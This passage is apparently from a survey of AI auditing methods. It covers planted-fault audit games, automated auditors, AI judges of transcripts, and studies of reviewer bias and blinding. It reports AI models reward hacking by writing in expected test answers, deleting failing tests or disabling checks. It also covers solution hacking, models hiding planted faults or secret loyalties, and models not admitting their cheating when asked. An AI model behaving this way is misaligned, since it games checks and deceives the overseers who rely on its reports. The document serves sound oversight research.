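The three best tools are black-box, but they need control over the raw text that enters the model. Many commercial services don't offer this control, so an outside auditor might have to ask the developer for it.

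The target's training affected the agent's success at least as much as the tools did. Averaged over all tool sets, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned the planted behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but in 22.2% on models that had learned it from demonstrations and had the stronger training. With the best tool, text continuation with a helper model, the agent found over 80% of the behaviours planted through documents. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

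White-box tools followed the same pattern. They raised the average success rate on the easiest group from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on models with the stronger training against confession. This seems to conflict with Casper and colleagues' case for deeper access, but the tools often provided information that the agent failed to use. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing in the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, yet agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Tools could also mislead the agent, because models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have.

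In other cases a tool greatly improved the agent's success rate. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle, which is a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words.

The headline rates are generous because the agent could make nine wrong accusations and still succeed. Every model had a planted fault, so the benchmark cannot measure a false positive rate. An auditor who had to name a single fault, or declare the model clean, would do worse with the same evidence.

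Some test models may also not clearly show the faults planted in them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a preregistered check of 13 AuditBench models built on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen3-14B did. Only seven passed. AuditBench's main results come from models built on the larger Llama 3.3 70B, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that all of those showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama model did. Still, if a model barely shows its planted fault, failing to find it is weak evidence about the auditor's ability.

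### What the auditor is given to read

An automated auditor's instructions influence the situations it invents to test a model. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with Petri, in which an auditor model plays the user and simulates the tools and files around the model under test. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour in question. The researchers averaged the scores of three judge models from different developers.

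The targets, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, were ordinary released models acting as coding agents, so there was no planted fault and no known right answer. The auditors were GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5. Some auditors received only their instructions. Others also received a real open-source codebase for inspiration, which earlier work had found makes tests more realistic. A third group received transcripts of the target attempting a related benchmark, along with the abstract of the paper that introduced it. The table gives the mean scores for reward hacking, which here means making a project's checks report success without doing the work. Each mean covers 20 runs, except one, which covers 18.

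| Auditor and target | Nothing extra | Codebase | Transcripts and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 auditing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |

Across the four pairs, reading the codebase cut the odds of a higher score to about a quarter (odds ratio 0.28, 95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.52). Reading the transcripts and abstract multiplied the odds by about 25 (12 to 49). When Grok 4.5 audited itself, changing what it read moved the score from almost no reward hacking to nearly the top of the scale.

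The transcripts themselves contributed little to the rise in scores. Supplying the abstract alone raised the scores almost as much, probably because it describes ways of cheating, such as deleting failing tests. With another team's wording of the same behaviour, the transcripts no longer raised the scores, but the codebase still lowered them in three of the four pairs. Slater and colleagues suggest that the codebase may limit the auditor's creativity, or that agents take fewer shortcuts when the task looks real. If the latter is true, the lower scores could be closer to what customers see.

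The codebase had no consistent effect on the other two behaviours. For sycophancy, tested by pressing the agent to approve a defective code change, the codebase lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's scores for DeepSeek from 5.7 to 4.1 and raised its scores for Grok from 3.4 to 5.0. For compliance with harmful requests, the provider's safeguards blocked GPT-5.6 Sol in two of the three conditions, so the researchers had to exclude its results.

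The three judges agreed moderately well when scoring the same finished transcripts. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle several judges and graded scores, was 0.63 for harmful compliance, 0.69 for reward hacking and 0.75 for sycophancy. However, much of the variation in scores arose before the judges read the transcripts. With no extra material, Grok 4.5 scored 1.7 under one auditor and 4.8 under the other, on the same behaviour and with the same instructions. Two outside auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about a model even if both read its records correctly.

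### Whether the results carry over to real audits

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, because training a model intensively on one behaviour can leave readable traces in its internal activity. Szablewski and colleagues tested this with 61 small models that had harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used up to seven methods to train each quirk, and adjusted the training so that the quirk appeared about equally often. How well four interpretability tools could read the quirk still depended heavily on the training method. Quirks were often harder to read when the researchers had blended them into an ordinary stage of training, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise. The models had only about a billion parameters, and the experiment tested individual tools rather than whole audits.

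However, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue in *How to train your model organism* that planting a fault often damages the rest of the model, and that this damage affects the audit. They re-examined 19 models from the same collection and found that those that had kept more general knowledge were easier to read with one of the tools (a correlation of 0.76). They also had an AI agent audit 163 medical models with a planted bias about patients' sex, age or race. Among models with the racial bias, those that had kept more medical competence revealed more about the bias, but among models with the gender bias, those that had kept more conversational ability revealed less.

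Red teams can also make faults unnaturally hard to find. Taylor and colleagues' red team set out to defeat the investigators, as a malicious developer might, but faults that arise by accident in training are perhaps not hidden in the same way. The detection rate for planted faults may therefore be higher or lower than the rate for natural ones. Automated auditors do find some natural faults. Anthropic says that one of its agents found unexpected behaviours in Claude 4 before release, though nobody knows how many it missed.

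Auditors in these games also have reason to expect a fault. The AuditBench agent had instructions to identify a planted behaviour, whereas a real auditor must decide whether there is anything to find and when to stop looking. Knowing specifics about the fault can matter even more. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) tested five fixed black-box techniques on models secretly loyal to one politician. The techniques found nothing unless the auditor already knew which politician, and even then they succeeded in at most 17% of attempts.

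Including faultless models partly answers this objection, because the auditor can no longer assume that every model has a fault. But it doesn't reproduce ordinary work, in which an auditor might examine many sound models before reaching a faulty one. The two games that included faultless models gave opposite results. At the end of one, auditors still suspected two of the three faultless models, while in the other they suspected neither of the two. Expecting a fault may make auditors both better at detecting real faults and more likely to raise false alarms, and these games are too small to separate the effects.

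The games tested very few human auditors, with four teams in the first, one team in the second and one person in the third. Automated auditors can run hundreds of trials, enough to compare tools on a given set of models, but more trials do not add more faults, and AuditBench has only 14 behaviours. The agents are also poor substitutes for people. Anthropic notes that its agents sometimes lose track during a long investigation in ways a person would not, so a tool that helps an agent may not help a human team. Stronger agents would probably improve on Haiku 4.5's results, though they would also face more capable targets. A better estimate for third-party audits would need many outside teams, each examining a different mixture of faulty and faultless models with the access it would have in practice.

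## How accurately people and AI models judge transcripts

When transcripts contain no planted fault to serve as the right answer, studies compare AI judges with one another or with people who have read the same transcripts. In one of these studies, AI judges missed between 7% and 83% of confirmed faults, depending on the model and the kind of fault.

### How a transcript review works

Auditors can get a fair estimate of how many transcripts contain a fault by reading a random sample, but if faults are rare, they will spend most of their time on clean transcripts. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) instead ran AI judges over every transcript. People then read some transcripts that the judges had flagged and some that they had cleared, aiming for 25 of each per benchmark. The faults were flaws in the benchmarks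 themselves, such as a task whose answer the agent could find in a file.

Reviewers also need a rubric that defines a fault. In Mohl and colleagues' rubric, 0 means no evidence, 1 means ambiguous signs, 2 means a clear flaw that does not seem to affect the result, and 3 means a clear flaw that affects whether the agent passes. A score of 2 or more counts as a fault. People usually gave ambiguous cases a 1, while the AI judges often scored them higher.

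The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses three AI models to judge each transcript, according to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Each model receives the rubric, examples of what does and does not count as cheating, the transcript, and the task's intended solution. The models rate their confidence in each suspected case from 1 to 10 and list the relevant messages, and CAISI counts cases with an average rating of 5 or more. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with judges that flag too much and clarifying the rubric where they disagree. CAISI found that giving the judges the intended solution made them much more reliable, because they had been mistaking legitimate solutions for cheating. It later contributed these practices to a joint guide with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and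 other evaluators, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

Next, people check a sample of the verdicts. If they read a larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the cleared ones, they have to weight the results. Say the judge flags 50 of the 500 transcripts, and people read 25 flagged and 25 cleared ones. Each flagged transcript they read then represents 2, and each cleared one represents 18. If they confirm 20 flags and find one missed fault, they estimate that the judge detected 40 faults and missed 18, which gives a sensitivity of 69%. Without the weights, it would be 95%. The estimate also changes a lot with each missed fault they find. It would be 100% if they had found none and 53% if they had found two.

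The auditor can now correct the overall rate. If the judge flags a share f of the transcripts, people confirm a share P of the flags, and a share M of the cleared transcripts contain a fault, the corrected rate is

P·f + M·(1 − f)

In the example, the judge flagged 10% of the transcripts and the corrected rate is 11.6%.

Correcting for an AI judge's errors can substantially change an estimate. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied "solution hacking", in which a model reaches the right answer to a science problem by guessing or searching when it should have derived it. An AI judge flagged about 13% of the physics solutions written by three leading models. Experts confirmed 54% of the flags they checked, but they also found hacking in 17% of the solutions the judge had cleared. Correcting for both kinds of error raised the estimated rate of hacking to about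 22%, with two thirds of it in solutions the judge had cleared.

The number of transcripts a review needs depends on its purpose. Mohl and colleagues calculate that about 75 clean verdicts from people who catch 80% of faults, or about 120 from an AI judge that catches half, are enough to show that fewer than 5% of transcripts contain a fault. Measuring the share of faults the judge catches takes far more transcripts. A usable estimate needs about 100 confirmed faults, so people would have to read about 1,000 transcripts if one in ten is faulty. Even with their enriched sample, Mohl and colleagues confirmed only 10 to 62 cases of each flaw.

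### Agreement between reviewers

Ren and colleagues gave three AI judges the same instructions and the same 300 solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 reached the same verdict on 92.5% of them, for a kappa of 0.81. With GPT-5.2 included, agreement fell to 0.62 on Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two reviewers. Gemini and Claude each flagged about 26% of the solutions, while GPT-5.2 flagged 46%. At least two judges flagged 29.5%, and all three flagged 22%. An auditor could therefore have reported a rate of 22% by requiring all three judges to agree, or 46% by using GPT-5.2 alone.

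The judges also responded differently to changes in the instructions. When Ren and colleagues tightened the rules to catch disguised shortcuts, GPT-5.2 flagged 73% of solutions and agreed only slightly with human experts (kappa 0.20). The researchers gave that model an earlier version of the rules instead.

People can disagree even more when a question is hard to define. *Where the Evidence Lives* (Ikeda and Ishikawa, 2026) studied a companion chatbot that stored observations about itself. An AI judge's verdicts implied that 25.5% of the chatbot's 184 entries were redundant enough to merge with earlier ones. Two members of the research team then labelled 100 pairs of entries, using the same wording the judge had received but without seeing its verdicts. They agreed on 58 pairs, when chance alone would have produced agreement on about 57, so kappa was 0.02. One coder marked 36 pairs as redundant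 and the other marked 24, with only nine pairs in common.

When Ikeda and Ishikawa corrected the estimate for the judge's errors, they got 37.5% using the pairs on which both coders agreed, 52.2% using one coder's labels and 63.0% using the other's. The judge found 5.8% of 398 pairs of Japanese entries redundant when its instructions were in Japanese, but 0.3% of the same pairs when they were in English.

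Reviewers would probably agree more often about misconduct than about whether a memory is redundant, because whether an agent lied about a test log is a less vague question. But some questions about misconduct are vague, such as whether "the main fixes are in place" plays down a failure. Correcting a judge against human labels is only useful if people can apply the rubric consistently.

### Accuracy against trusted answers

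Whether an agent finished its task is one of the simpler things to judge. *CUAAudit* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) tested how well five models that can read images judge this for agents working on desktop computers. Each model saw the instruction and a screenshot of the final state. Accuracy, measured against the benchmark's own labels, was 82–91% on macOS tasks, but 66–75% on Windows and 68–79% on Linux.

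The two best judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, so newer models would probably do better. A judge that saw the whole transcript might also do better, since a final screenshot can't show everything an agent changed. Accuracy has the same weakness as raw agreement. If agents failed 80% of their tasks, a judge that always answered "not done" would be 80% accurate.

Judging how a model reached its result is harder. Ren and colleagues had experts with PhDs in the relevant field label 300 solutions as hacked or honest without seeing the AI judges' verdicts. The final panel took a majority vote of the three AI judges, except that no model judged its own solutions. The panel agreed with the experts 75.4% of the time. It missed 39% of the hacked solutions and wrongly flagged 17% of the honest ones. The miss rate was 24% in mathematics, 42% in physics and 56% in chemistry.

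The AI judges agreed with one another much more than with the experts. The kappa between Gemini and Claude was 0.81, but their kappas with the experts were 0.53 and 0.52 on the solutions used to refine the judges' instructions. These figures come from different samples, but the gap is consistent with the two models often making the same mistakes. An early version of the judge tended to accept text that looked rigorous. In one solution, a model wrote that it had checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The judge accepted this, but the expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867.

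The panel flagged only 2.2% of 603 solutions to easy problems, so its false positive rate on them was at most about 2.2%. Testing the panel only on easy problems would therefore have greatly understated its false positive rate on hard ones. The experts' labels are also uncertain, because only one expert labelled each solution. Some of the panel's apparent errors may be the expert's, and the study can't show how often two experts would have agreed.

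Mohl and colleagues tested AI models as judges of agent transcripts, using people's grades as the reference. The table shows the share of confirmed flaws that each model found and the share of sound transcripts that it wrongly flagged.

| Flaw in the benchmark | GPT-5.4: found | GPT-5.4: false alarms | Claude Sonnet 4.6: found | Claude Sonnet 4.6: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can get at the answer | 70% | 16% | 42% | 5% |
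| Unclear answer format | 25% | 3% | 45% | 11% |
| Agent can pass by guessing | 93% | 14% | 44% | 6% |
| Broken tools | 74% | 11% | 17% | 8% |

Neither model was consistently better. Counting a flag from either one raised the share of unclear formats found to 61%, but the false positive rate was 13%. The figures are also rough. Those for broken tools are based on ten confirmed cases, so the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4's 74% runs from 42% to 100%. Because broken tools were rare, only 16% of GPT-5.4's flags for them were correct.

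Many false alarms arose because the judge lacked context about how the benchmark was supposed to work. In one benchmark, agents have to install the software as part of the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised this, but GPT-5.4 often treated the resulting difficulties as broken tools. In a customer-service benchmark, GPT-5.4 flagged the ordinary exchange between customer and agent as an information leak. An outside auditor who receives transcripts without a description of the task could easily make the same mistakes.

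Giving auditors more of the record can improve their accuracy, though the evidence is thin. Mohl and colleagues cite BenchGuard, an automated auditor of benchmarks. On a set of scientific programming tasks, adding full agent transcripts to its other material raised the share of known flaws it found from 83.3% to 91.7% with one model. Those percentages would fit a set of only twelve known flaws, in which case BenchGuard found one more with the transcripts. On a biology benchmark where only transcript summaries were available, the effect was inconsistent. A summary may leave out the command or error message that proves a fault, so a developer that gives auditors only summaries may be withholding evidence they need.

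### Reviews by government institutes

CAISI used its three-model tool to search its past evaluations for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who reported the results in November 2025, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it. In CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software vulnerabilities, 4.8% of the logs contained a success due to cheating. Agents had crashed the target server with a generic attack instead of exploiting the specified vulnerability. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, the rate was 0.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, agents had looked up newer versions of the code in 0.1% of logs and disabled checks in 0.2%.

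Hamin and Edelman present these rates as lower bounds and don't estimate how many cases the tool missed. On Cybench, CAISI found only four cases, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, and none by the other models it had tested. People can easily verify four cases by hand, but four are too few to conclude that one model cheats more than another.

*Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025), a review by the UK's AISI, covered 6,390 transcripts from nine models that each attempted 71 hacking tasks ten times. AISI made its most important finding without relying on an AI judge, by plotting the length of the transcripts. About 30% of one model's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and nearly all of the model's messages in them were refusals, which it typically entered through the tool for submitting answers. Its score was therefore a poor measure of what it could do on those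 tasks. A keyword search for a standard refusal phrase confirmed the 30% figure.

AISI used an AI judge for vaguer behaviour, such as gradually giving up on a task. It ran the judge on a small subset of the transcripts, spot-checked some results and then treated the output as accurate, so the review gives no error rate for the judge. The judge did not see the models' hidden reasoning or tool outputs. It was more reliable on single messages than on whole transcripts. This need not conflict with the BenchGuard result, because the judge was looking for particular statements, which a reader can recognise without seeing the rest of the transcript.

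AISI tested its judge more carefully for a later study, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. It revised the judge several times to reduce false alarms and estimated the miss rate from cases of cheating found by hand. The judge found attempted cheating by every model in the study, and AISI still calls the results lower bounds. Cases that people have already found can show whether the judge recognises familiar kinds of cheating, but they are little help in estimating how often it misses kinds that nobody has noticed.

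The study also gives auditors a reason to read the models' actions themselves. When AISI asked the models about their conduct, they did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The cheating was often missing from their written reasoning.

### A worked case: AI medical scribes

AI medical scribes draft a clinical note from a consultation, and a clinician then signs it. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) is an audit of three commercial scribes, conducted independently of the companies that sell them. The researchers ran the same 142 consultations through the products, using recordings and scripts that involved no real patients, and obtained 565 notes.

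Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 as important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then checked each of these against the full note and the consultation transcript. They were told to reject an alleged error if they could defend doing so. GPT-5.4 decided the cases on which they disagreed.

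The panel upheld 618 errors, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Some were serious. Two products recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations, and one product supplied the brand name of a chemotherapy drug when a patient's name was inaudible.

Two clinicians checked separate samples of alleged errors without knowing which ones the panel had upheld. A physician who co-wrote the study confirmed 20 of 21 upheld errors, and a clinician with no other part in the study confirmed 12 of 12. But they also confirmed all the errors in their samples that the panel had rejected, nine of nine and four of four. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that this could mean either that nearly all the alleged errors were real or that clinicians tend to accept what they are asked to check. The panel had rated the rejected errors as highly important, so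 many may well have been real. Invented errors that the researchers knew to be false would have made a better control.

Fox and colleagues then measured how much the rate depended on the review itself. They had Claude Opus 5 judge the 1,295 alleged errors in 115 of the notes again, with a lenient instruction but the same evidence and other settings. They now told it to keep any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even a minor or arguable one.

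| Reviewer and instruction | Alleged errors upheld | Notes with at least one upheld error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction raised the share of errors upheld from 9.3% to 79.0%. Changing the model under the strict instruction doubled the share of notes with an error, but adding a second model and a tiebreaker to Claude Opus 5 barely changed the rate. The lenient review upheld every error that the panel had upheld and 889 more, so the two standards differ in their threshold for upholding an error rather than in which errors they rank as worst.

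There is no independent answer for where to draw the line, so neither figure is the true rate. The clinicians were closer to the lenient standard on the few rejected errors they saw. A scribe company and its critic could both audit these notes honestly, yet one could report that 28% were faulty and the other 97%. Rates of "misleading reports" by coding agents probably depend on the standard in the same way, so anyone comparing two such rates needs to see both rubrics. The choice of records also matters, since even under the strict standard the share of notes with an error ranged from 13.5% to 43.4% across the four sources of consultations.

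### Faults that no reviewer flagged

The panel and the clinicians judged only errors that Claude Opus 5 had proposed. Nobody measured how many errors all twelve searches missed, so the study's sensitivity is unknown, even if its precision is close to perfect.

Omissions are probably the largest gap. They made up 23.1% of the upheld errors, but between 54% and 86% of the errors in earlier audits by human reviewers. Those audits covered other products and consultations, but the strict standard also contributed to the difference. The panel upheld 6.1% of the alleged omissions from the dedicated search, compared with 24.6% of the alleged fabrications. Fox and colleagues re-examined 40 of the rejected omissions, and the panel had rejected 10 of them because the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

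AI judges also have trouble noticing omissions. In a companion study that Fox and colleagues summarise, researchers tested judges on notes from which a known fact was missing. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5, the judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 for missing content. Listing the facts in the consultation first and then looking for each one in the note helped, but this method still caught only 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones.

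Judges of agent transcripts may have the same weakness. Suppose the program-repairing agent describes the bugs it fixed but leaves out the three tests that still fail. Every sentence in its report could be true, and a judge that checks the report claim by claim would find nothing wrong. To catch the omission, the judge would have to work out from the test log what the report should have mentioned.

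Reading records that a judge has cleared is the most direct way to find what it missed. When Ren and colleagues' experts read solutions that the first version of the judge had cleared, they found hacking in 21% of them. Mohl and colleagues' graders also read cleared transcripts, but they could see the AI judges' output, which may have led them to overlook the same flaws. The graders could also miss flaws independently, because the transcripts were long and full of code, and the judges found some problems that people would have struggled to find unaided. Flaws that both the graders and the judges missed make the judges' measured sensitivity too high.

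Auditors could reduce this problem by adding a few transcripts with planted faults to those under review, without telling the human checkers or the AI judges which ones. The auditors could then measure how often each group misses faults, though only for the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

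## Whether hiding information from reviewers changes their judgments

An auditor can blind reviewers by not telling them which transcripts contain planted faults, and by hiding other information that might sway their verdicts.

| Information to hide | Bias it could cause | How to hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the model or developer | Trusting or distrusting a company; an AI judge favouring its own model family | Replace names with codes |
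| Whether a person or an AI wrote the text | Prejudice for or against AI writing | Remove authorship labels |
| Experimental condition, such as whether the agent had extra safeguards | Expecting the treated group to do better | Shuffle the records and describe every task in the same way |
| Outcome, such as whether a customer lost data | Judging a decision by its result | End the record before the result |
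| Hypothesis, such as a suspicion that the agent lied | Looking only for evidence that fits | Ask a neutral question and mix suspect records with ordinary ones |
| Other reviewers' verdicts | Copying them, or staying close to them | Collect verdicts separately |

What to hide from reviewers depends on the question. An auditor who compares two companies' agents gains most from hiding the names. If the question is whether an agent was careless before it deleted a database, hiding the deletion matters more.

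### A masking protocol

The person who masks the records should not judge them. Suppose an audit team wants to compare how honestly two companies' agents report failed tests. Before anyone reads a transcript, the team writes down the rubric, the details to mask and the planned analysis. A coordinator then replaces company and model names with neutral words and gives each transcript a random code. The coordinator keeps the key that links codes to names, shuffles the transcripts, and includes a few twice to check whether reviewers are consistent.

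Reviewers work separately and submit a verdict with reasons for each transcript. When every verdict is in, the coordinator locks them, for example by giving a dated copy to a third party, and only then opens the key. Reviewers who later change their minds can add a note, but the analysis uses the locked verdicts.

Researchers already use many of these steps. In *Software Delegation Contracts* (2026), a study of how easy coding agents' work is to review, three AI reviewers each judged the same 64 pieces of work, in a different order and with new codes for each reviewer. They saw a neutral task description, the code changes, the visible test result and the agent's report with revealing file paths removed. They did not see the experimental condition or the results of hidden tests. For *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026), researchers registered three blind evaluations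 in advance, covering 1,885 pairs of outputs, and did not look at an evaluation's results until all its votes were in. They also checked whether the rater's choices drifted over time or favoured one side of the screen.

Masking can still fail if the text reveals its source. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) hid vendors' names from its raters, but gave less weight to answers shown with citations because the choice and style of sources might identify the vendor.

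No published study appears to have randomly assigned auditors of a frontier AI system to either masked or unmasked records. The evidence on how blinding affects reviewers comes from other kinds of judgment, some of them quite far from auditing.

### Names and reputations

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested how a stated source affects AI models' opinions of a text. Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each wrote 50 statements on each of 24 contested topics, 4,800 in total. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source. The others attributed the statement to a person, to a person from France, China or the United States, to an unnamed AI model, or to one of the four models. Many of these attributions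 were false.

When no source was given, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of rater and writer. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered all four models' ratings. DeepSeek's fell the most, by 6.2 percentage points across all topics and 24.4 points on international politics, where Grok 2's fell by 14.2 points and o3-mini's by 2.6. In one case, DeepSeek rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese person would be expected to hold the opposite view.

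The effect of a label therefore depended heavily on the topic, and an average over all topics understates the effect where it was largest. But the models were rating opinions, while an auditor who checks a claim against a test log has firmer evidence. The four models are also old now.

Newer models still tend to give higher scores to papers by well-known researchers. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, had five models rate 600 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading AI conference. Each model rated the same paper with no author line and with an author of low, middle or high standing. Claude Opus 5 scored the same papers 0.5 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 10, when the author was famous than when the author was little known. For four of the five models, the rise was between 0.2 and 0.6 points.

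An AI judge might also favour models from its own family. *Identity-cued scoring asymmetry in LLM verification of realist CMO extraction* (Søfteland, Kvernebo and Bhatti-Søfteland, 2026) tested this on a demanding reading task. Five models worked from 74 starting points to extract explanations of how a programme's context and mechanism lead to its outcome, and one verifier from each of the five families scored the explanations from 0 to 3. At first, four of the five comparisons showed an advantage for the verifier's own family.

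Much of that advantage reflected differences in the verifiers' general strictness, which averaged 0.43 points. The researchers adjusted for this, then compared the remaining advantage with how much a verifier's scores changed when it scored the same item again. The remaining advantage was clearly smaller than this retest variation for three of the five families, and the result was borderline for Claude and Codex.

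A bias smaller than retest variation can still matter in a large audit, because random variation mostly cancels out over thousands of transcripts while a consistent preference remains. The study mainly compared families, so it does not show how much hiding the names would have changed the scores.

### Human or AI authorship

Haverals and Martin (2025) measured the effect of authorship labels in *The human-authorship halo*. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. They then asked 556 people and 13 AI models which version better matched the intended style. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels.

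| Labels | People who chose the AI's version | AI models' choices of the AI's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

People and AI models both favoured whichever text was labelled as human-written, and the AI models did so more strongly. The paper's main figures, 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for AI models, are the differences between correct and swapped labels. The smaller difference between correct labels and no labels, 7.5 points for people and 19.6 for AI models, is more relevant to an auditor deciding whether to remove correct labels. The bias persisted when the researchers tested the models with the plainer labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". Judgments of literary style depend heavily on taste, so these effects are probably larger than they would be for a factual question.

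Police reports are closer to the records an auditor reads. In what the researchers call a triple-blind experiment, Adams and colleagues had 92 police supervisors give 354 ratings of 80 reports. The supervisors had an average of 21.8 years' experience of approving reports. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, officers had used Draft One, an AI product from Axon, for 20 of the reports. The supervisors did not know which ones, and their guesses were no better than chance.

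The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy (p = 0.038), but their ratings of overall quality did not reliably differ, and they approved about 22% of both kinds. Ian Adams, one of the researchers, told the ACLU that the accuracy effect would move a report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. Prejudice against AI is unlikely to explain the lower ratings, because the supervisors couldn't identify the AI-assisted reports. The accuracy result is fairly weak, though, and would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing six dimensions. The experiment also had no group that knew which reports were AI-assisted, so it can't show whether blinding changed the ratings.

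### Experimental conditions

Medical researchers have studied blinding for much longer, by comparing trials in which assessors knew which patients had received the treatment with trials in which they did not. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a systematic review, reports almost no average difference across objective and subjective outcomes combined. The ratio of odds ratios was 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.13), where 1 means no difference and lower values mean that unblinded assessors reported larger benefits. For subjective yes-or-no outcomes, one study in the review found a ratio of 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96), so unblinded assessors substantially exaggerated the benefits.

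Trials with blinded assessors may also differ from other trials in other ways, so a better test is to have blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same patients. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a later meta-analysis, combined three studies that did this and concluded, with moderate certainty, that unblinded assessors probably overestimate benefits.

If AI audits are similar, blinding would have little effect on whether reviewers find three failures in a test log, but more effect on whether they think the statement "the main fixes are in place" plays those failures down.

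### Knowing how things turned out

Experts judge the same decision more harshly when the outcome is bad. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors scored diagnostic decisions in six ambiguous cases. Each case had two versions, which differed only in a final sentence saying whether the patient did well. Scores averaged 6.26 out of 10 after good outcomes and 5.25 after bad ones, where 5 or below means insufficient performance.

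Knowing the result may also change what evidence an AI auditor finds. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, interviewed 46 adults and had GPT-5 predict from the transcripts how each would answer 25 moral dilemmas. Claude Opus 5.5 then audited the transcripts twice for evidence about the answers to 17 of the questions. It saw the person's answer, GPT-5's prediction and the reasoning for it in one audit, but only the transcript and the question in the other.

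The informed auditor found relevant evidence for 63% of 60 correct predictions, but for only 15% of the 453 wrong ones. The blind auditor found evidence at nearly the same rate for both, about 53% of the correct predictions and 51% of the wrong ones. These two rates are calculated from the blind audit's overall results, in which the auditor found evidence for 52% of the 782 pairs of person and question, and GPT-5 was right in 43.1% of the pairs with evidence and 41.0% of those without.

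Su and colleagues attribute the informed auditor's gap to hindsight, but the two audits also asked different questions. The blind auditor counted any evidence that bore on the decision, even a general trait. The informed auditor had to find a passage that favoured one option over another, ignoring any that supported GPT-5's answer as strongly as the true one. That exclusion matters only when GPT-5's answer is wrong, so it could have produced part of the gap without any hindsight. A cleaner test would give both auditors the same question and hide only the true answer and GPT-5's answer from one of them.

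The blind verdicts were fairly consistent between auditors. In 81% of the pairs, a second auditor, a model from OpenAI's GPT-6 family, agreed with Claude about whether evidence existed (kappa 0.63).

### Suspicions and earlier verdicts

Telling a reviewer what to look for can distort the verdict even if the reviewer can check the facts. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two AI judges that assessed the same database migration. Both had access to the database and confirmed that all 200 rows had moved correctly. One had also received a false warning, supposedly from an expert who had screened the run. That judge deferred to the expert and failed the run with a score of 0.70, while the other gave it 0.99. This single example doesn't show how often such distortion happens.

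*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that AI judges also give different scores when they see information about earlier evaluations. The researchers tried to correct this for one combination of model and task, but neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the effect.

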